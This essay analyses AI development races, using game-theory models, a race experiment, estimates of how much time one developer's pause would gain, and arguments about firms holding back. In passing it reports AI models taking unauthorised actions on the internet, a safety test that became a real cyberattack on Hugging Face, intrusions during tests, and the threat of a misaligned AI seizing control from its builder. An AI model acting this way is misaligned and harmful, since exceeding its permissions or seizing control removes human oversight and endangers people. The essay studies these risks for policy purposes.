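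In a short race, the chance of being found out makes little difference, because an unsafe developer who is caught loses one step's benefit but can still win the prize. It matters much more when the prize is far off and developers depend on the benefits from each step. Safe strategies then do well, sometimes even where the risk is so low that the developers would earn more by taking it. In a short race among many developers, the region where they choose safety of their own accord disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, who then wins.

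### Unequal developers

In that model, every developer competes with every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network, where each competes with its neighbours and copies them. On a regular grid, where all developers have the same number of neighbours, the results hardly change. On a "scale-free" network, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer in short races, though regulation is still needed.

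The most connected developers, or hubs, lead this change. In a short race they tend towards safety, and others imitate them. When Cimpeanu and his co-authors fixed hubs as permanently safe, a small minority of them moved much of the population towards safety. This effect depends on hubs earning more because they play more games. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the network behaved much like the grid.

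For everyday safety standards, a regulator could reasonably conclude that it should start with the most influential companies. That conclusion is less useful for the capability deadline, because the simulations measure how many developers are unsafe, not when the first of them goes ahead.

### People in a laboratory race

Experimental evidence on these questions is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. Each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being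 the last.

Each player earned 1 unit per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

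Players chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90. A separate test of players' taste for gambling did not predict their choices either. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

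The other player's previous choice mattered more. After a rival chose unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. In more detailed versions of the analysis, the ratio was nearer 1.8 or 1.9. Another model, of a type the researchers had preregistered, accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Its estimated effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

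The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had made an unsafe choice, being ahead no longer lowered these odds. All these findings came from exploring the data after the registered predictions had failed, and Fernández Domingos and Han say the findings do not establish cause.

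The players in this game faced very different conditions from those a company faces. They were individuals risking a few pounds for about 20 minutes, with no investors, staff or regulators to answer to, and they could see exactly how far ahead their rival was. The largest difference is that a setback in the game hit only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit the losers as well. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people act more hastily when a rival does, but it is not a basis for estimating how many months of caution a board of directors would give up.

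### Telling the two games apart

Whether a developer should hurry because its rival is hurrying depends on the payoffs. Suppose that each of two developers gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But a lone racer's payoff of 4 depends on it keeping control of what it builds. If losing control is as bad for the racer as being beaten, which is worth 0, then a 50% chance of losing control lowers the expected payoff from 4 to 2.

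| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

This is now an assurance game like Grace's. Let *q* be the chance that the other developer holds back. On average, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when 3*q* > 1 + *q*, which means *q* is above one half.

Which game a developer is in depends on what it would do if it were certain that its rival would hold back. A developer that would still race is in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty or some other change in the payoffs will stop it. A developer that would hold back needs confidence in its rival, and good information may be enough. If the payoff of 4 for racing alone shrinks as the risk grows, the game changes from the first kind to the second when a lone racer's chance of losing control passes one in four.

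If each player is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, the rules of the 2026 experiment create different games depending on the maximum risk. Below about 13 per cent, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Between 13 and 52 per cent the race is a prisoner's dilemma, between 52 and 92 per cent it is an assurance game, and above that safety is best whatever the other player does. At 90 per cent, a player choosing between these two strategies should have been safe if there was even a 3 per cent chance that the other would be, yet people were unsafe more than half the time.

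Part of the explanation is that players could gain by being unsafe just once. A player who is unsafe in one round and safe in the rest finishes half a step ahead of a completely safe rival and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, that one unsafe round carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The two teams in Armstrong's model also started lowering their caution with a small cut, of a tenth. So developers that would never choose an all-out race over mutual restraint may still end up in one, because each small cut gives a developer an advantage while the others are careful.

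More elaborate models also find that the outcome depends on the level of danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose their speed, and both face a disaster if capability runs ahead of safety. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, only pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities) is stable. In between, either can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that firms willing to stop only if their rivals do can end up in a war of attrition when they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped.

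Rivals may also face different incentives. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, one ahead of the other, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause, and if neither does, both race, especially when they are nearly level. The cases in between include the assurance game and a lopsided game in which the leader would rather pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Reassurance would work on that leader but would only encourage the laggard to race. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all makes pausing rational more often, which fits the older result that ignorance is safer.

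### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is usually against the racer's own interest. It addresses people who believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Much of the paper accepts these beliefs for the sake of argument and examines the downsides of racing.

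Winning the race does not protect the winner from most of the dangers. A misaligned AI could seize control from whoever built it. A rival that expects to lose could start a war to avoid losing, and a race would also strain the nuclear balance. Solving alignment would remove only some of these risks. The others require treaties, laws and institutional changes, which take longer than a race allows.

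Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for whether a system is too dangerous to use, and these are of little use to a developer that would lose the race by stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

Winning the race may also gain a developer less than it hopes. Dominating a rival may require a lead of many model generations, and the rival can shorten that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centres. If AI begins to improve itself, the leader may extend its lead quickly, but it also becomes more likely to lose control of its system.

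Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work through the argument in a series of payoff tables. They start with a prisoner's dilemma like the one above, except that each side gets 2 when both race. They first lower that 2 to 1 to account for the added dangers, then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory may not bring domination. They write that racing is then "no longer the dominant strategy", but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back and still beats it if the rival races, so a cautious player would probably race.

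The last change turns the table into an assurance game by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation itself. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival's chance of doing the same is above one third. They ask readers not to take the figures literally, but the order of the steps is informative. Their case depends on cooperation being valuable and achievable, or on racing alone being more dangerous than their third table assumes.

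### If being second is worse

People who favour racing can accept nearly all of this and still disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on superintelligence reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes that passage to dispute the usual picture of an arms race.

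*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the most careful version of this view. When an investment is risky, a firm can normally wait, let a rival go first and learn from its mistakes. Waiting doesn't protect anyone if the rival's mistake would kill everybody. A state then faces the same catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so only the fear of being beaten affects its choice.

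The assurance game shows how much that fear matters. If holding back alone is worth −4 instead of 0, holding back is the better choice only when the rival's chance of doing so is above five in six. If it is worth −9, that chance must be above ten in eleven, and few governments have ever had that much confidence in an adversary. Rendall and colleagues think that officials who reason like this might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They warn that if several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

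Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, because the rival will take it as proof that restraint is hopeless. In 2025 they could cite modest government spending and researchers who still moved freely between countries as signs that no race between states had begun. This answer is weaker for companies, which are plainly competing already.

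Even when a rival is certain to race, a developer can leave catastrophe out of its comparison only if joining the race would add nothing to the danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close competitor adds a great deal. Suppose a rival racing alone would run a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but a contest would raise the risk to 50 per cent and give each side an even chance of winning. If a disaster is worth 0, the developer's own success 1 and a rival's success 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, then holding back is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) and racing is worth 0.5 × (1 − *e*/2). Holding back is better whenever enmity is below about 0.55. A company that would merely lose customers to a careful competitor is surely below that threshold, unless it counts its own defeat as more than half as bad as a disaster for everyone. A government that expects conquest may sincerely place itself above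 the threshold, and no argument about shared danger will then be enough while it believes the rival will not stop.

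## Estimating how much time one developer's pause would gain

A developer willing to pause regardless of what its rivals do needs to know how much its pause would delay the dangerous system. In the example of A, B and C, one developer's pause didn't change how fast the others worked, but real rivals react. They may slow down because they no longer have new models from the leader to learn from. They may also speed up because customers, staff, investors and chips move to them from the paused company. This movement is called *displacement*.

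### The estimate

Let L be the leader's *lead*, the number of months by which its build date comes before its nearest rival's. The leader pauses for P months and then carries on at its old speed. During the pause, the rival loses a fraction *f* of its speed because it has less to copy, and gains a fraction *g* through displacement. Each month, it therefore makes 1 − *f* + *g* months' worth of progress, and by the end of the pause it is (*f* − *g*)P months behind its own schedule. Whichever of the two developers now finishes first sets the world's date, which moves by

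*the smaller of P and L + (f − g)P*

The estimate is only illustrative, and the values of *f* and *g* in this table are invented. The lead is three months and the pause lasts twelve.

| What rivals do | *f* | *g* | Progress they make during the pause | World's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0 | 12 months' worth | 3 months later |
| Slow down by a quarter | 0.25 | 0 | 9 months' worth | 6 months later |
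| Speed up by a quarter | 0 | 0.25 | 15 months' worth | no change |
| Speed up by 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 16.8 months' worth | 1.8 months earlier |

In the last row, the rival finishes 4.8 months ahead of its own schedule. This exceeds the leader's three-month lead, so the leader's one-year pause makes the dangerous system arrive sooner. For the world to gain the full twelve months, the rival would have to lose three quarters of its speed.

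If two developers are tied for first, L is zero and the formula reduces to (*f* − *g*)P. A twelve-month pause by one of them then gains three months if it slows the other by a quarter, loses three if it speeds the other up by a quarter, and has no effect if the other's pace doesn't change. A developer tied for first can therefore delay the date only if its pause slows its rivals.

If *f* is larger than *g*, a longer pause gains more time, up to the limit set by P. If *g* is larger, a short pause can be better than a long one. With a three-month lead and a *g* of 0.4, a pause of about two months gains its full length, because the rival can't catch up in that time. Each additional month reduces the gain by 0.4 of a month, so a pause of seven and a half months gains nothing and a longer one loses time.

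The formula holds only if the rival is still building when the pause ends, so it suits a pause that starts early. If the leader stops when it is about to finish, the rival has three months of work left. That work takes four months if the rival has slowed by a quarter and 2.1 months if it has sped up by 40 per cent. A pause at the last moment therefore always gains some time, because the rival still has work to do however much displacement speeds it up. But unless *f* is large, the pause gains little more than the lead.

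P is the number of months of progress lost, which can be far smaller than the number of months an activity stops. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models Anthropic's decision to start its next large training run six weeks late. In the model, the late start delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

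### How close together the leading companies are

The best public evidence on L comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that five models from three American companies scored within three points of one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166.

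Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. That gives a rough rate of two points a month, so the three points between the October models amount to about six weeks. The following month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. A five-point lead would be two and a half months, but comparing a new model with ones released weeks earlier exaggerates its maker's lead, because rivals have unreleased work of their own.

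Amodei, who works at one of these companies, has a similar view. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". For one American company pausing alone, L is therefore between zero and about three months.

The index covers only models that outsiders can test, but a build date depends on the models a company has internally. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to the public, and must have had a working version even earlier. A company could be half a year ahead of its rivals while its public models look no better than theirs. No outsider has measured the leads in unreleased models, and the companies can only guess at their rivals' progress.

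### How far behind Chinese developers are

The gap between countries is larger. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

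Other measurements cover open-weight models, and many of the strongest are Chinese. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between two OpenAI models released in March and April 2026, which put it six or seven months behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several tests, including one of furniture assembly from photographs, where the lag was also about seven months. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found its cyber skills well below those of the latest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

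The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. A developer can train for well-known tests, so a model may look closer to the frontier on those than on unfamiliar work. Every estimate here also measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current score, while the formula requires how much later the follower will build the dangerous system. The two are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leaders to get from that score to the dangerous system.

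It may not, because the gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in scores. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

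So Chinese developers are only months behind despite having a small fraction of the hardware. Skill explains some of this, and copying may explain some of the rest. The value of *f* depends heavily on how much copying explains.

### Rivals that learn from the leader

A follower can learn from a leader's model by *distillation*, in which it collects the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also read the leader's published research or hire people who know what the leader has tried. Even the news that a method works can be valuable, because it helps others avoid spending time on methods that don't.

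In explaining why his company wants to lead, Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the leader's progress speeds up other developers, a pause by the leader should slow them down, so *f* should be above zero.

*America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, takes this idea furthest. It argues that if Chinese developers mostly follow American models, the United States might slow AI development worldwide by slowing its own, without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and cites mainly "a few interesting tweets" as evidence. The essay also notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use, so American developers learn from Chinese ones too. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American models.

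Nobody has made that measurement, and it would not give *f* directly. A developer that gets 30 per cent of a model's ability from distillation would not necessarily be 30 per cent slower without it. It might pay people to write the training examples, or generate them with its own model, and lose only a little time.

The slowdown would also come late, because a follower seven months behind would still have seven months of released models to learn from when the leader stops. It might hardly slow during a six-month pause, but in a two-year pause it would run out of better models to copy and have to do the work the leader had been doing. The *f* in the formula is an average over the whole pause, so it should be larger for a longer pause.

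It probably also differs between rivals. A laboratory that depends on distillation loses a lot when the leader stops. OpenAI and Google would lose less if Anthropic stopped, because they run large research programmes and already have models about as good as Anthropic's. The rivals with the largest *f* are therefore likely to be those furthest behind, and they do not set the date when one American company pauses alone.

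*America First* points out that a company can release new capabilities more slowly without slowing its own research much. Unlike a pause, this doesn't delay the world's date by itself, because the leader still finishes at the same time, but it can lengthen the leader's lead. If twelve months without releases slowed the followers by a quarter, a three-month lead would become six months. A later six-month pause would then delay the world's date by the full six months if the followers carried on at their normal speed.

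Some kinds of learning cut L suddenly. Someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished model without repeating the work. Parrack warns that theft or copying could eliminate much or all of the American lead over China overnight, and judges that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. Parrack argues that a pause would give these companies time to improve their security, though the pause itself doesn't prevent theft.

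### What moves to rivals during a pause

Chips are the easiest to reason about of the things that can move. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is much less than 3.5 because experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones. It is close to the square root of 3.5, and if that relation holds generally, it gives a rough value for *g*.

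If one of three equally sized companies pauses and hands all its chips to the other two, each rival has 50 per cent more computing power and works about 22 per cent faster. In a twelve-month pause with a three-month lead, that speedup cancels nearly all the gain. A single rival of the same size that received all the chips would work about 41 per cent faster. The worst row of the table therefore requires something close to a complete handover to one competitor.

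A company that pauses is more likely to keep its chips and stop buying new ones. That would still help the other companies, because Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months. At that rate, the next year will add roughly one and a half times the capacity that exists now. If one of the three companies stops buying for a year and the others split its share, each ends the year with about 30 per cent more capacity than it would have had. Their average gain over the year is 17 per cent, which makes their research about 8 per cent faster and brings their dates forward by one month. Even one month may be too high an estimate, because they would also need buildings and electricity for the extra chips.

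Customers can move to a rival faster than chips can, since many need only change a setting in their software. They bring the rival revenue, which attracts investors and pays for more research later. But serving them may slow the rival's research at first, because it takes chips that could have been used for experiments. If the pausing company keeps selling its existing models, few customers will have a reason to leave until a rival's are clearly better.

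Staff moves could add to the time gained or reduce it. Researchers who want to build the most capable systems may leave a company that stops building them, and take their knowledge with them. But Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people his company has recruited came because of some responsible practice it was known for. A pause might attract more such people, some of them from rivals. Amodei is describing his own company's appeal, though, and no published count shows whether more people would leave or join.

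The formula assumes that displacement ends with the pause. But a customer who has signed a three-year contract elsewhere won't come back when the leader resumes, and neither will most of the engineers who left. If the rival therefore keeps some of its extra speed until it builds the system, the formula understates the harm.

### A better-measured case: carbon leakage

Nobody has measured displacement in AI, but economists have studied a similar effect in carbon emissions for decades. When one country limits its emissions, some of its factories lose business to factories abroad, and its lower demand for fuel makes fuel cheaper for everyone else, so emissions rise elsewhere. The leakage rate is that rise as a share of the cut at home. At a leakage rate of 20 per cent, if a country cuts 100 tonnes, emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes and global emissions fall by 80.

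*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent and averaged 14 per cent. Charging importers for the carbon in their goods lowered the average to 6 per cent.

Studies of real policies have mixed results. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol led countries to import about 8 per cent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without such targets.

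The average leakage rate of 14 per cent would have only a small effect if it applied to AI. If a rival of equal size received 14 per cent of the leader's research resources, the square-root relation implies that it would work about 7 per cent faster. Over a year's pause, the rival would do less than a month's extra work. People who assume that a careless company will gain everything a careful one gives up are assuming a leakage rate of 100 per cent, far above what economists usually find for carbon.

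There are three reasons to expect more leakage in AI. Moving a steelworks takes years and a great deal of money, while a software engineer can change employers in weeks. Carbon policies have also mostly been mild, adding a little to the costs of firms that stayed open, whereas a pause stops part of a company's work altogether. Finally, the one well-known model with extreme leakage describes an industry rather like AI. In *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, Babiker (2005) assumed that large producers have lower costs and that buyers don't care whose product they get. He found leakage of as much as 130 per cent, which means that a cut in the rich countries raised the world's emissions. AI models are closer substitutes for one another than most manufactured goods are, though not perfect ones.

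A more serious difference between carbon cuts and a pause is how leakage affects the benefit. With 14 per cent leakage, the world still keeps 86 per cent of the carbon one country saves. Extra time is a weakest-link good, so even with no leakage, a year's pause by a leader who is three months ahead gains only three months. A low value of *g* means that a pause is unlikely to backfire, but it can't raise the time gained above the length of the lead.

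### AI that speeds up AI research

Today's leads may not last until the deadline, because AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. The complete form of this process, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors themselves, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

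The developer who is ahead will pull further ahead in capability, because the best model makes the fastest researcher. But L is measured in months, and if two developers go through the same stages at the same speed, a three-month lead stays at three months, however fast research becomes. Similarly, if two cars are three minutes apart on the same road and each speeds up as it passes the same signpost, the distance between them grows but they stay three minutes apart.

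A lead in months grows only if the leader gets through the same stage faster than its rival. More computing power could make the leader faster, and it should matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company can use extra chips to run more AI researchers. Suppose a Chinese developer will need seven months to reach the present American level and another twelve to get from there to the dangerous system. An American company working 1.9 times as fast at equal capability would complete that second stage in just over six months. The gap would grow from seven months today to nearly 13 at the deadline.

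The formula needs this projected gap, so today's figures may understate what a pause by the whole American industry would gain. They may also overstate it, because a rival could steal the improved model or speed up its own research by using the leader's released models. If a follower stays the same number of points behind on Epoch AI's index while the pace of progress doubles, its gap in months would halve.

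The American companies, by contrast, have models that are about equally good, so each gets about the same help with its research. One of them could gain several months by keeping a much better model to itself, but outsiders would find that hard to detect. If the leader pauses long enough for a rival to overtake it, the rival will then have the better model for doing research.

### The estimate with late-2026 figures

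The available evidence gives a range for L, but doesn't show whether *f* − *g* is positive or negative. The next table shows what a twelve-month pause would gain for several combinations. One American company pausing alone would have a lead of zero to three months. If every American developer paused together, the lead would be seven months, the average Chinese lag from 2023 to 2025.

| Lead | Rivals a quarter faster | Rivals unaffected | Rivals a quarter slower |
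|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3 months earlier | no change | 3 months later |
| 3 months | no change | 3 months later | 6 months later |
| 7 months | 4 months later | 7 months later | 10 months later |

For a single company, the middle column is the most reasonable starting point. Its nearest rivals do most of their own research, which suggests a small *f*, and the arithmetic on chips suggests a small *g* unless the company gives its hardware away. A year's pause would then gain between zero and three months. The right-hand column is more plausible for the American industry as a whole than for one company, because Chinese developers seem to learn more from American models than American companies learn from one another. American export controls also limit how many of the unused chips China could buy.

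How useful these gains are depends on how much time the alignment work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. One company cannot gain a year by itself on any of these figures. For the whole American industry to gain a year, Chinese developers would have to lose more than 40 per cent of their speed with a twelve-month pause, or a little over a fifth with a two-year pause. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and points out that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

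## Deciding whether to hold back alone

A company that paused by itself in late 2026 could expect to gain between zero and three months. Few managers would pause if that were the only benefit. But there are several ways to hold back, some of which sacrifice far less than stopping, and holding back may also change what rivals and governments do. Many people at the leading companies object that stopping would make matters worse, because somebody less careful would finish the work.

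### Five ways to hold back

The mildest step is to withhold a finished model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could repair important systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the programme's first weeks.

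Withholding a model helps against dangers that come from its users, but it does much less about the capability deadline, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. In March 2026, before the restricted release, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much Mythos Preview helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but the model was clearly speeding up the company's research while the public had no access to it.

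Delaying training affects the deadline more directly. The two main stages of training are pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. A company can postpone either stage and keep selling its existing models, so its revenue doesn't have to fall right away. But chips and researchers rarely sit idle during a delay, which weakens its effect. If the company uses them for experiments, the postponed run will start later but produce a better model.

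To slow recursive self-improvement, a company can also release a new model but keep its own researchers from using it for a while. The company loses little by doing this as long as each new model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the researchers were really not using the model.

Stopping entirely gives up the most revenue, staff and influence, and no leading company has done it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

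Finally, a company can promise to hold back if others do. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company gives up nothing by making such a promise until somebody accepts it, and a willing rival learns that it would not be pausing alone. But a company with no intention of pausing could make the same promise. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own promise specifies none of these.

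### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

People at careful companies often defend their work by saying that somebody worse would take their place. Anthropic makes a mild version of this argument when it warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe by letting "the least cautious actors catch up". The argument justifies building a dangerous technology oneself only if four premises hold. A replacement must exist, it must build the technology about as soon, and its system must be more dangerous. The careful developer's presence must also do enough good to outweigh the harm of speeding up development.

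If any one of the three leading American companies held back, the other two could plainly replace it. Evidence that they relied heavily on that company would count against this. For example, if Anthropic stopped releasing models and its rivals' progress then stalled, Anthropic would have been less replaceable than its managers thought. The premise is false for the industry as a whole, because if every company held back, no one would be left to replace them.

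The replacement would also arrive at about the same time, judging by public models, which are only weeks apart. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models could refute this by finding that one company is a year ahead. The argument would then fail for that company, although its managers would probably still find it appealing.

The claim that the replacement would be more dangerous is much weaker. The developer that takes over would be the next in line, not the most reckless in the world. If Anthropic stopped, that would probably be OpenAI or Google, and the difference in care may be small. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in July an OpenAI safety test turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own tests.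 The article adds that in August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. If outside evaluators ran the same tests on every company's security, monitoring and models and found little difference, the claim would fail.

Each company is also judging itself. If all three believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. Employees know their own company's precautions better than its rivals', many joined because they admired those precautions, and all are paid to continue the work.

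The hardest thing to test is whether a careful developer does more good than harm by staying in the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contains part of Amodei's essay. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley supposes, for illustration, that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if your company builds the system quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. He concludes that stopping alone is then a bad bet.

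But the company gets its 80 per cent only if it finishes first. In a race between three equal companies, it wins one time in three, so staying raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. Leaving would be better if it made the other two more than seven points safer by giving them less reason to hurry. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, with full enmity, µ = 1 and no team aware of anyone's capability, going from three teams to two raises the chance of a safe outcome from 33 to 50 per cent. Those teams all have the same selfish motives, so the 17-point gain is not a forecast, but it suggests that one competitor's effect on the others' haste can matter more than a real difference in care.

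A company that is nearly certain to win has a better case for staying. If it would finish first nine times in ten, its departure would have to make the others 18 points safer. But such a company probably has a long lead, so it could gain more time by pausing.

Amodei describes the good that a careful company can do as a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example when it published a policy on dangerous capabilities in December 2023, since Anthropic had published one that September. But the British government had asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November, so OpenAI might have written one anyway.

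In a footnote, Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. That weakens the case for leading, because a company slightly behind could keep some of its influence while putting less pressure on its rivals to speed up. The case would look weaker still if rivals copied Anthropic's practices only when doing so required little sacrifice, or if they regularly moved up their own launches after Anthropic's.

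The replacement argument also fails if nobody knows how to build the system safely. A careful developer's system would then be as deadly as a careless one's, so leaving the work to others would do no extra harm. Amodei's promise to stop in that case is therefore consistent with his refusal to stop now.

### Promises with a clause about rivals

Anthropic has applied this reasoning to its own safety policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what others did. It replaced that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that promises to act alone no longer made sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

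Anthropic's new policy requires the company, while it is ahead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. This summary of the relevant appendix comes from a comment quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong discussion of an imagined pause.

Critics saw this as a retreat, and it is clearly a weaker promise, but it gives up less time than it seems to. Unless rivals slow down, a company that pauses alone gains no more time than its lead, so one that holds back until its lead runs out has gained all the time it could. Unfortunately, a selfish leader in Armstrong's model that knew its lead would also use all of it for precautions, so Anthropic's rule requires no more caution than competition alone would allow. The rule also requires the company to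 know its lead, which it can only estimate, so a nervous company could decide too early that its lead had gone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar exception. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

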